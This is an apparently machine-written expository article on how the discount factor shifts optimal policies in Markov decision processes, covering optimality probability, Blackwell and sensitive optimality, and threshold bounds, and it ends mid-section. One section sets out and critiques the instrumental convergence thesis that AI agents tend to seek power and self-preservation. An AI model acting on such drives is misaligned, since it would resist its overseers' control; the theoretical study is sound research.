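# How the discount factor changes which policies are optimal across reward functions in Markov decision processes

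## Decision processes, discounting and two senses of convergence

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of choice over time. At each step, an agent in one of several states picks an action, collects a reward and moves to another state. Economists use the model for problems such as when to replace an engine, and it is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards. The usual way to weigh early rewards against late ones is to multiply each reward by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter.

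Changing the discount factor γ can change which behaviour is optimal even when the agent's goal and environment stay the same. It can also change how often the same behaviour is optimal for agents with different goals. Writers on the risks of advanced AI are particularly interested in the second effect, because some of them argue that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

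### States, policies and returns

The standard definitions are in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A finite process has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. Its transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). Rewards can also depend on the action, but in most of what follows they depend only on the state, so a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state.

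A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward of the present state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that some optimal policy for a discounted problem depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. The agent therefore never needs a rule that varies with the date or with its own history, and in a small process one can list every policy worth considering.

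In an example with three states, A, B and C, the agent can stay at A or move from A to B. From B it must go to C, a terminal state, which it can never leave. A and C are both 1-cycles, meaning states where the agent can stay forever. The rewards are 0.6 at A, 0.2 at B and 1 at C. An agent that starts at A and stays there receives 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1−γ). An agent that starts at A and leaves immediately receives 0.6, then 0.2, then 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.2γ + γ²/(1−γ).

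| γ | Return from staying at A | Return from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 6.00 | 8.88 |
| 0.99 | 60.00 | 98.81 |

Staying is optimal below γ = 0.5 and leaving is optimal above it. A change like this in the set of optimal policies for a fixed reward function is called an optimal policy shift.

To simplify the comparison, we can drop the first 0.6, which both policies collect, and rescale the rest. Staying then scores 0.6, and leaving scores 0.2(1−γ) + 1·γ, a weighted average of the reward on the way and the reward at the destination. Only the next state matters as γ falls towards 0, and only the destination matters as γ rises towards 1. At exactly γ = 0, the original sum contains only the reward of the state the agent already occupies, so all policies tie, and at γ = 1 the sum is infinite. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted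 Agents Tend to Seek Power*, avoid both problems by taking limits as γ approaches 0 and 1.

### The effective horizon

Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 myopic and say that it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), expresses this far-sightedness as a number of steps. It equals the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step. It is also the expected number of steps in a process that continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops, which is how Gazi and colleagues explain the name. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, also interpret γ as an interest rate and as a mathematical trick that keeps the infinite sum finite.

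The same increase in γ lengthens the horizon far more when γ is close to 1. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lists horizons of 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 4 for 0.75, 16 for 0.938 and 512 for 0.998. Most horizons of interest correspond to values of γ just below 1. Rewards beyond the horizon still count; at γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, yet about 35 per cent of the total weight (0.9¹⁰) falls on rewards after the tenth.

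How close γ must be to 1 for an agent to count as far-sighted depends on the environment. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent chooses once among three paths, each of which ends in a steady stream of reward. At γ = 0.2, the first path is best. At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second path is best, even though the third gives more reward per step in the long run (11 versus 10). The third stream starts one step later, and that delay outweighs the extra reward until γ passes 10/11, or about 0.909.

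### Visit distributions

A policy's return depends on where the agent goes and on the reward assigned there. Turner and colleagues separate the two using the discounted visit distribution, written f. Its entry for a state is the sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the agent is in that state, or the expected sum if chance is involved. In the three-state example, the distribution is (1/(1−γ), 0, 0) for staying and (1, γ, γ²/(1−γ)) for leaving. At γ = 0.9 these are (10, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 8.1).

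The terms of the return can be grouped by state instead of by date. Each state then contributes its reward times its entry in f, so the policy's value is the dot product f·r, where r is the list of rewards. For leaving at γ = 0.9, this is 1×0.6 + 0.9×0.2 + 8.1×1 = 8.88, as in the table.

The entries of f always sum to 1/(1−γ), so changing the policy can only move weight between states. Some authors multiply f by (1−γ) so that its entries are shares that sum to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does this for a machine that starts in good condition under the optimal replacement policy. The discounted shares are 0.6897 for good and 0.3103 for worn, against long-run shares of 0.6667 and 0.3333, because discounting shifts weight towards the starting state.

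Because the discount weights have a fixed total, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy and doesn't change their order. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the order either, so restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 loses no generality.

### Drawing goals at random

Describing what holds across goals requires a distribution over reward functions. In the reference distribution used here, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The optimality probability of an action or trajectory is the share of reward functions, weighted by the distribution, for which it is optimal at a given γ.

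In the three-state example, leaving A is optimal when r(A) is less than (1−γ)r(B) + γr(C). Because r(A) is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it falls below any number w in that range with probability w. The optimality probability of leaving is therefore the average of the right-hand side, which is 1/2 at every discount factor because each reward averages 1/2.

That share stays constant even though the optimal action changes with γ for a third of all reward functions. Near γ = 0 the agent compares A with B, and near γ = 1 it compares A with C, so the optimal action changes somewhere in between whenever r(A) lies between the other two rewards. For half of these reward functions the optimal action switches from staying to leaving, and for the other half it switches from leaving to staying, so the changes cancel.

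They stop cancelling when one action leads to more choices than another. The calculation needs the expected maximum of k uniform draws. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k+1) = k/(k+1). One draw averages 1/2, the better of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. (The same averages enter POWER, Turner's measure of how useful a state is across goals.)

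If the agent can also move from B to a second terminal state, D, then an agent that leaves A can finish at whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The optimality probability of leaving becomes (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from one half for a myopic agent to two thirds for a fully far-sighted one. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of one action to be optimal for more reward functions than its alternatives.

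Whether reward functions agree more at long horizons depends on whether one compares first actions or whole trajectories. The chance that two randomly drawn reward functions make the same first action optimal rises from 1/2 near γ = 0 to 5/9 near γ = 1, as leaving A becomes optimal for more reward functions. The chance that they make the same whole trajectory optimal falls from 3/8 to 1/3, because near γ = 1 the optimal trajectories split evenly among the three places where the agent can settle.

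The uniform distribution represents ignorance about the goal, not a forecast of what anyone will build. The results depend on this choice because, as Turner and colleagues concede, a sufficiently tailored distribution could make any part of an environment look convergent.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Interest in these shares comes from an older, informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, to protect their goals and themselves, and to acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts those tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue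 them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Time already has a place in the argument. The case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and a footnote allows that an agent with a very high discount rate might not bother to develop a technology. (A high rate there means impatience. Sutton and Barto use "discount rate" for γ itself, so that in their usage a high rate means patience.)

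Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals with a claim about what agents will actually pursue, and that the first does not establish the second. Money would serve many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Optimality probability deals with this only if we stipulate that the reward function includes everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and that the agent acts optimally on it. Real systems may meet neither condition.

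The thesis can be formalised without discounting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives agents random utility functions over final outcomes, drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, and finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. The claim's predictive value may be limited, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Only the final outcome has value in that setting, whereas questions about γ arise when agents receive rewards along the way.

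### Two questions in one word

"Convergence" can mean that the optimal policy for a single reward function stops changing as the discount factor γ approaches 1, or that many reward functions share an optimal action at some fixed γ.

In a finite process, every reward function has a Blackwell optimal policy, which remains optimal for all discount factors γ sufficiently close to 1. How close γ must be depends on the reward function, and the optimal policy can change more than once before that point. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the optimal choice changes from left to right and back to left as γ increases. Checking only γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 would wrongly suggest that the discount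 factor makes no difference.

Optimal policies can stop changing as γ rises even though different goals still favour different actions. Suppose the agent's only decision is which of ten terminal states to enter. The best choice is the state with the highest reward, whatever the value of γ, so each goal's optimal policy is the same at every γ. But if rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, each action is optimal for only a tenth of goals. Turner and colleagues prove a general result for rewards drawn this way, which is that if no reward function can produce an optimal policy shift, there is no instrumental convergence.

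Most goals can also share an optimal action at one discount factor even though some of their optimal policies will change as γ rises. Suppose one action leads straight to a terminal state X and the other leads to a corridor, from which the agent picks one of nine rooms that all lead to a terminal state Z. The best of the nine rooms has an expected reward of 9/10, and by the method used above, the probability that entering the corridor is optimal is 1/2 + 0.4γ(1−γ). This probability is close to 50 per cent near γ = 0, rises to 60 per cent at γ = 0.5, and returns to about 50 per cent near γ = 1, where only the comparison of X with Z still matters. At least one in six of the goals for which the corridor is optimal at γ = 0.5 must therefore switch to X as γ approaches 1.

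## A choice between a small early reward and a large late one

From a starting state, an agent can move either to state E, which gives a reward of x at every step forever, where x is between 0 and 1, or to state D, which gives no reward but leads to state P, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Counted from the first move, the discounted return is x/(1−γ) for going to E and γ/(1−γ) for going through D. The optimal policy therefore switches from E to D as γ rises past x.

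The threshold also depends on how long the agent must wait. If the agent must pass through k states with zero reward before it reaches P, it compares x with γᵏ, and the threshold is the k-th root of x.

| Early reward x | Worthless steps | Threshold γ | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.979 | 48 |
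| 0.9 | 10 | 0.990 | 95 |

For a given x, the horizon that makes waiting worthwhile grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A reward during the wait lowers the discount factor above which waiting is optimal. If D gives a reward of w instead of 0, with w less than x, this threshold is (x−w)/(1−w). In the earlier three-state example, with rewards 0.6, 0.2 and 1, the threshold is 0.5.

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, but the optimal return is a continuous function of γ, a known result that Feinberg and He (2026) restate in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. An agent that makes the wrong choice when γ is close to the threshold therefore loses little return. For example, with x = 0.9 and γ = 0.91, choosing E gives about 1 per cent less return than the optimal choice.

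### Which environments allow a shift

In some environments no reward function produces a shift. Turner and colleagues prove a condition that separates these environments from the rest, provided that moves are deterministic and rewards depend only on the state. The optimal first move from a state can change with γ, for at least one reward function, if and only if the agent can move from there to two states E and D such that:

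- D leads directly to some state P, and E does not; and
- either the start does not lead directly to P, or E leads directly neither back to itself nor to D.

The first requirement means that the choice between E and D affects what the agent can do next. If every first move led to the same set of next states, the agent could take the highest reward now and lose nothing later.

The second requirement can hold in two ways. If the start does not lead directly to P, the agent must first take a step elsewhere, as in the example above. If the start does lead directly to P, a shift is possible only when the agent must leave E at once and cannot go straight from E to D. Suppose E gives a reward of 1 and then leads to a terminal state with zero reward, while D gives 0.6 at every step forever (so D also serves as P). The early reward is larger here, but the agent receives it only once, so E is better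 when 1 exceeds 0.6/(1−γ), that is, when γ is below 0.4.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a tidier proof than the original paper. In outline, suppose that E is the best first move when γ is near 0, so E's reward is at least as large as D's. Suppose also that at some larger γ the best plan goes to D, then to P and onwards, and is better than every plan that starts with E. If E led directly to P, the agent could collect E's reward and then continue from P as before, which would be at least as good as going through D. This contradicts the second assumption, so E does not lead directly to P.

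Now suppose that the start leads directly to P, that the agent can stay at E, and that the route through D is best. Let V be the return from D onwards and W the return from P onwards, so that V = r(D) + γW. Staying at E forever returns r(E)/(1−γ), which must be less than V, so r(D) ≤ r(E) < (1−γ)V. Substituting this bound on r(D) into the formula for V gives V < (1−γ)V + γW, and hence V < W. The agent would then do better by moving straight to P, which contradicts the assumption about D. If E leads to D instead of back to itself, the agent could visit E first and then take the route through D, for a return of r(E) + γV. This must also be less than V, which again gives r(E) < (1−γ)V and the same contradiction.

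For the converse, the thesis uses rewards that force a shift. When the start does not lead directly to P, the rewards are 0.1 at E, 1 at P and 0 everywhere else, so E is the best move when γ is near 0. At γ = 0.2, the detour returns at least 0.2, while a plan that begins with E returns at most 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.17, from rewards of 0.1 on each of the first two steps and 1 on every later step. When the start does lead directly to P, rewards of 1 at E, 0.99 at D and 0.9 at P also force a shift. At γ = 0.2, starting with E returns at most 1.05 and the detour returns at least 1.17.

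A small environment shows how little it takes to create a shift. It has three states, called high, middle and low after their rewards.

- If the agent can move from any state to any state, and can also stay where it is, the greedy policy goes to the high state and stays there. Every step then pays the maximum, so the greedy policy is optimal for every reward function and every γ.
- If the agent can never stay where it is but can always move to either of the other two states, the greedy policy alternates between high and middle. This is again optimal for every reward function and every γ, because no other plan visits the high state sooner or more often.
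- If we also remove the move from high to middle, shifts become possible. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, an agent at the low state can alternate between high and low, for a return of 1/(1−γ²). It can also cycle through middle, high and low, for a return of (0.9 + γ)/(1−γ³). The two are equal at γ = 1/9, and above that the longer cycle is better.

### Which reward functions produce one

Even where shifts are possible, many reward functions may never produce one. In the earlier three-state example, only a third of reward functions produce a shift when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. This is a counterexample to the conjecture in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that if some reward function has a shift in an environment, almost all reward functions do.

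The thesis also lists some reward functions whose optimal policies cannot change with γ in any deterministic environment. If only one state has a reward, for instance, the best plan at every γ is to reach that state and return to it as quickly as possible.

This stops being true when transitions are random. Suppose one route reaches the rewarded state with probability 1/2 and otherwise never reaches it, while a second route always reaches it but takes one step longer. The first route is better when γ < 1/2, and the second is better when γ > 1/2. For environments with random transitions, the thesis only conjectures that some condition like the one above exists.

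Replacing rewards with penalties can also make the optimal policy shift as γ changes. Suppose the agent can move immediately to a state X, where it can stay or leave for a neutral terminal state. Alternatively, it can take one neutral step and then enter a terminal state Y. If X and Y each give a reward of 1 per step and all other states give 0, the agent goes to X and stays there at every γ. If X and Y each give −1 per step instead, the agent can go to X and leave after one step, for a penalty of 1, or go to Y, where an endless penalty starts one step later and has a discounted total of γ/(1−γ). It chooses Y when γ is below 1/2 and X when γ is above 1/2.

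### Preferences that reverse and reverse again

The optimal choice can also switch back as γ rises, as in the earlier fork from Samiei and colleagues. This can happen even without negative rewards. Suppose the left branch of a fork gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2.5 on successive steps, the right branch gives 0, 3.25 and 0, and both then end in the same terminal state, which has value zero.

| γ | Left: 1 + 2.5γ² | Right: 3.25γ | Better branch |
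|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.65 | left |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.63 | tie |
| 0.65 | 2.06 | 2.11 | right |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 2.60 | tie |
| 0.9 | 3.03 | 2.93 | left |

The left branch's return minus the right branch's is 1 − 3.25γ + 2.5γ², which is zero at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. Below 0.5, the agent goes left for the immediate reward of 1. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it goes right, because the 3.25 at the second step outweighs the immediate reward and the left branch's 2.5 at the third step is discounted too heavily to make up the difference. Above 0.8, it goes left again, because discounting is light enough for the left branch's larger total reward (3.5 against 3.25) to decide the choice.

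Subtracting the right branch's rewards from the left's at each step gives 1, −3.25 and 2.5, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes, so the better branch can change at most twice as the discount factor varies. In this section's first example, E has the larger reward on the first step and the smaller reward on every later step, so the sign changes once and the optimal choice can shift only once.

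The two fork environments that Samiei and colleagues use fit this rule. In the hazard fork, described earlier, the differences are 10, −50 and 50, so the sign changes twice. The right branch's advantage is greatest at γ = 0.5, where it returns 12.5 and the left branch returns 10. At γ = 1, the right branch's gain and loss cancel. In the trap-jackpot fork, the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 200 four steps later. The sign changes only once, and the optimal choice switches from left to right when 200γ⁴ exceeds 10, at γ ≈ 0.47.

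Two branches can also tie at one discount factor while the same branch is better on either side of it. If the left branch gives rewards of 1, 0 and 4 and the right branch gives 0, 4 and 0, the left branch's discounted return exceeds the right's by (1−2γ)². The left branch is therefore better at every γ except 0.5, where the two tie. Feinberg and He define an irregular point as any discount factor at which the set of optimal policies changes, which includes isolated ties like this one.

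### How many times two trajectories can swap

The number of irregular points is always finite, but the theorem that Feinberg and He restate gives no explicit bound. Turner and colleagues show that two trajectories in a deterministic environment can swap at most 2|S|−2 times, where |S| is the number of states.

Their argument starts from the fact that an agent with a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited, after which its trajectory repeats. Every trajectory is therefore a path of ℓ states followed by a cycle of k states, with ℓ + k ≤ |S|. Its return is a finite sum for the path plus the discounted sum for one round of the cycle divided by 1−γᵏ.

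To compare two trajectories, we subtract one return from the other and multiply by both denominators. The result is a polynomial in γ whose degree is at most the longer path length plus both cycle lengths minus 1, which is never more than 2|S|−1. The trajectory with the higher return can change only at a root of this polynomial, and there are at most 2|S|−1 roots. One is at γ = 0, because both trajectories begin in the same state, and another is at γ = 1, where both denominators are zero, so at most 2|S|−3 lie between 0 and 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a limit of 2|S|−1 for a stochastic setting.

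Turner and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is |S|−1, roughly half the limit they prove. It cannot be lower than |S|−2. Suppose the agent can either stay at the start forever or walk through all the other states in turn and stay at the last one. After rescaling, the difference between the two returns is a polynomial of degree |S|−2. We can choose rewards that give this polynomial any coefficients, so we can place all of its roots between 0 and 1.

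The same degree count proves the conjecture for many pairs of trajectories. If the two cycles have the same length, we multiply by only one denominator, and the limit drops to |S|−2. This covers any two trajectories that end in 1-cycles. The conjecture also holds when the trajectories share no state after the start, because together they then use at most |S| states. The count does not settle the case of trajectories that share states after the start and end in cycles of different lengths. The 2022 thesis still lists the general statement as a conjecture.

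### How many shifts one reward function can have

A limit on swaps between two trajectories gives only a loose limit on the total number of shifts, because an environment can contain many trajectories. Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 trajectories and more than 500,000 pairs. The upper limit in the thesis is 2|S|−1 times the number of such pairs, summed over all starting states. Turner and colleagues conjecture a far smaller limit, of order |S|², and this conjecture also appears in the thesis.

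A known result about shortest paths implies that the |S|² conjecture is false. The result concerns a road network with n junctions, where each road has length a + bλ. The numbers a and b differ from road to road, but λ is the same for all of them. According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), Carstensen was the first to prove that the shortest route between two given junctions can change n^Ω(log n) times as λ varies. That is at least n raised to some constant multiple of log n, which eventually exceeds n² and every other fixed power of n. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan show in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018) that this holds even for networks that can be drawn without roads crossing.

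We can turn such a network into a decision process as follows.

1. Make a copy of the network for each time step, so that the agent always enters a given copy of a road at the same time t. This multiplies the number of states only by a fixed power of n.
2. Replace each road by two successive states with rewards c and d, which together add γᵗ(c + dγ) to the agent's return.
3. Restrict γ to a very narrow range. Within it, γᵗ(c + dγ) is almost a straight line, and by choosing c and d we can give that line any height and slope. The line can therefore stand for the length of the road, with a minus sign because the agent maximises its return.
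4. Make the range so narrow that the remaining curvature is smaller than the gap between the best route and the second best, measured at one value of λ between each pair of neighbouring changes.

The optimal trajectory then changes at least as often as the shortest route does. Since the number of states is a fixed power of n, the number of shifts grows faster than any fixed power of |S|, including |S|². The construction needs finely tuned rewards, and all of its shifts occur within a tiny range of γ, so it does not show how many shifts a randomly drawn reward function has.

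## A near-tie that no discount factor settles for every goal

For any one reward function, the optimal policy may change many times as γ rises, but it stops changing at some point below 1. David Blackwell proved this in 1962 for every decision process with finitely many states and actions, which is why a policy that stays optimal from that point on is called Blackwell optimal. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, restate the result by splitting the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, with a single policy optimal throughout each.

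Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof in two steps.

1. Under a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. Cramer's rule solves the equations and expresses each value as one determinant divided by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so the value is a rational function of γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values at a state. Such a difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points.
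2. There are finitely many policies and states, so there are finitely many crossing points in total, and one of them is the largest. Above it, no two policies change order at any state. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this last stretch therefore stays optimal all the way up to 1.

In the earlier three-state example, the return from leaving minus the return from staying is 0.4γ(2γ−1)/(1−γ). This difference is zero only at γ = 0 and γ = 1/2, and it is positive for every γ between 1/2 and 1, so leaving is Blackwell optimal.

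The point from which a Blackwell optimal policy is always optimal can be lower than the point at which its last rival drops out. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent chooses once among three actions, all of which lead to the same terminal state with zero reward. Their returns are:

- a₁: 1
- a₂: 6γ − 8γ²
- a₃: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The action a₁ is optimal up to γ = 1/4, worse than a₂ between 1/4 and 1/2, and optimal again from 1/2 upwards. At γ = 3/4, a₃ ties with a₁, with a return of exactly 1. Solving the problem at that discount factor might therefore give a₃, although a₃ is worse than a₁ at every other discount factor. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, so here it is 3/4, not 1/2, the point from which a₁ stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier authors often confused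 these two values.

### Average and sensitive optimality

An average-optimal policy maximises long-run reward per step. Every Blackwell optimal policy is average-optimal, but the converse fails, because the long-run average ignores everything that happens in a finite time. All three actions in the example above have a long-run average of zero, so all three are average-optimal. (Grand-Clément and Petrik say in passing that a₃ is not, but this is a slip.)

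The same thing happens when goals are drawn at random. In the earlier environment, where nine rooms lead to the terminal state Z, an agent whose reward is highest at Z can pass through any room and still be average-optimal. To be Blackwell optimal, it must pass through the room with the highest reward of the nine.

In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria between these two, called d-sensitive optimality, where d can be −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy's shortfall is the return of a Blackwell optimal policy minus the policy's own return. The policy is d-sensitive optimal if, from every starting state, its shortfall divided by (1−γ)ᵈ tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. A larger d makes the test stricter. The following three routes all lead to the same terminal state, which has zero reward.

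| Rewards on the route | Shortfall | Values of d for which the route passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0 | all |
| 0, then 1 | 1−γ | −1 and 0 |
| 0, then 0 | 1 | −1 only |

At d = −1, the test multiplies the shortfall by 1−γ, which removes any finite loss, so passing it means average optimality. At d = 0, the shortfall itself must vanish, which rules out the route that never collects the reward. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) calls this level bias optimality. At d = 1, the test also rules out collecting the reward a step late. Veinott showed that a policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it passes the test at every d.

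In a process with n states, passing at d = n−2 is enough. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much smaller d is enough when transitions are deterministic, of order √n if the rewards are also whole numbers of limited size.

### Why no discount factor is high enough for every goal

Every reward function has a Blackwell threshold below 1, but there may be no single discount factor above all these thresholds. In the earlier fork between an immediate stop worth x per step and a delayed destination worth 1, waiting becomes optimal only when γ passes x. For any γ below 1, we can choose an x between γ and 1, and stopping immediately is still optimal for that reward function. Turner and colleagues use an environment of this kind to make the same point.

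When two destinations have almost equal value, the optimal policy may not make its final shift until γ is very close to 1. If x is 0.999, the agent waits only when its effective horizon exceeds 1,000 steps. Raising x toward 1 moves the shift arbitrarily close to γ = 1. If x is exactly 1, stopping is optimal at every γ, so no shift occurs.

A longer wait also raises the threshold, even when the destinations' rewards differ greatly. If the agent can have 0.01 per step at once or 1 per step from the hundredth step onwards, the two plans tie at an effective horizon of 22 steps. Denis studies environments of this type and proves that knowing any two of the distance, the small reward and the large reward is not enough to choose γ. For every γ, some environment consistent with the two known values has an optimal policy at that γ that is not even average-optimal.

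Even with a discount factor above the threshold, an agent that has to learn may not find the optimal policy. Denis ran delayed Q-learning on a small environment with a threshold near 0.847. This algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to find a policy whose return is within a chosen tolerance of the optimal return. With γ less than one ten-billionth above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, the agent learned to go to the small nearby reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion samples per run. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, it learned to go to the large reward in all five runs, but needed about 100 billion samples. Just above the threshold, the two policies' returns differ by less than the tolerance, so the algorithm can return the suboptimal policy without violating its guarantee.

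### The share of goals still to settle

No discount factor settles every goal, but the share of goals still unsettled falls to zero as γ approaches 1. Let the rewards of the stop, the waiting state and the destination be x, w and y, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After the earlier rescaling, stopping scores x and waiting scores (1−γ)w + γy = y + (1−γ)(w−y).

Near γ = 1 the agent compares x with y. Its choice at a lower γ differs from its choice near γ = 1 exactly when x lies between y and y + (1−γ)(w−y). Because x is uniform, the probability of this is the interval's length, (1−γ)|w−y|. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, so |w−y| averages 1/3. The two choices therefore differ for a share (1−γ)/3 of reward functions, which is 3.3 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.33 per cent at γ = 0.99.

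Only a third of reward functions ever produce a shift here. Among those, the share that has yet to shift at γ is 1−γ, so their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half have shifted by an effective horizon of 2 steps, but one in a hundred has yet to shift at a horizon of 100, and one in a thousand at a horizon of 1,000. Because of this heavy tail, the average horizon needed is infinite, even though the typical one is very short.

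The unsettled share also tends to 0 in every other finite environment as γ approaches 1, because the unsettled set keeps shrinking and each reward function leaves it at its own threshold below 1. At any given γ, the optimality probability of an action differs from its limit by at most the unsettled share. Turner and colleagues' results for γ near 1 therefore hold approximately at lower discount factors too, if the share is small there.

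How quickly the share falls depends on the environment. Suppose the agent must pass through k waiting states, each with an independent uniform reward. Waiting then scores y + (1−γᵏ)(v−y), where v is a weighted average of the k waiting rewards. As before, the first move at γ differs from the final one with probability (1−γᵏ) times the average of |v−y|. That average falls from 1/3 when k = 1 towards 1/4 as k grows, because v gets close to 1/2.

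| γ | 1 waiting state | 10 waiting states | 100 waiting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.33% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 0.999 | 0.033% | 0.26% | 2.4% |

With 100 waiting states and γ = 0.9, the destination gets almost none of the discounted weight. The agent in effect compares the stop with the early part of the corridor, and its choice matches its final one for only three in four reward functions. When k is more than 1, the optimal move can change more than once as γ rises, so for some reward functions it may already match the final move, then change and change back. The unsettled share could therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

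### Bounds for whole-number rewards

The thresholds in the fork come arbitrarily close to 1 because x can be any number below 1. If all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, the closest near-tie is between W−1 and W, and the optimal policy in the fork stops changing by an effective horizon of W steps. Every larger environment with such rewards also has a bound on the discount factor if its transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. An ordinary planning algorithm run at a discount factor above the bound returns a Blackwell optimal policy, although many slow down as the effective horizon grows.

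Allamigeon and colleagues credit the first such bound to Andersson and Miltersen, who derived it in 2009 for a class of two-player games that includes decision processes. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound for decision processes that needs no assumption about how the states connect. They write the crossing points of two policies as roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and show that 1 is also always a root. A general theorem gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of such a polynomial, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. The polynomial has degree 2n−1, where n is the number of states, and its coefficients can be very large. For 10 states, M = 2 and W = 2, the formula guarantees that the policy has settled only once the effective horizon reaches about 10²⁸⁰ steps.

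Allamigeon and colleagues reduce this to about 1.9 million steps with two changes. The first is to compare only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal if no change at a single state improves it, and it cuts the degree to n−1. The second is to replace γ by the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so that the question becomes how close a root can be to 0. A polynomial a₀ + a₁ρ + a₂ρ² + … with whole-number coefficients has no positive root very close to 0. If a₀ is not zero, its size is at least 1, and the remaining terms can cancel it only if ρ is at least 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient. (If a₀ is zero, we first divide by a power of ρ.)

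The effective horizon equals 1 + 1/ρ, so a lower bound on ρ gives an upper bound on the horizon. In the table, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and c is a positive constant that differs between entries.

| Transitions | Value of 1/ρ that is always enough | Value of 1/ρ that some environments need |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | (2W−1)·Mⁿ⁻¹ |
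| Deterministic, W fixed | exp(c·√n·log n) | exp(c·(n log n)^(1/3)) |

For random transitions, the two entries grow the same way with M and almost the same way with W. They differ by a factor of roughly 2ⁿ, and Allamigeon and colleagues call closing this gap an important open problem. The lower entry for deterministic transitions holds for infinitely many n.

### An environment that settles at 1,545 steps

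The lower limit for random transitions comes from a simple environment. Allamigeon and colleagues define it with costs to minimise, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs. With n = 10, M = 2 and W = 2, the environment has ten states in a row, s₀ to s₉.

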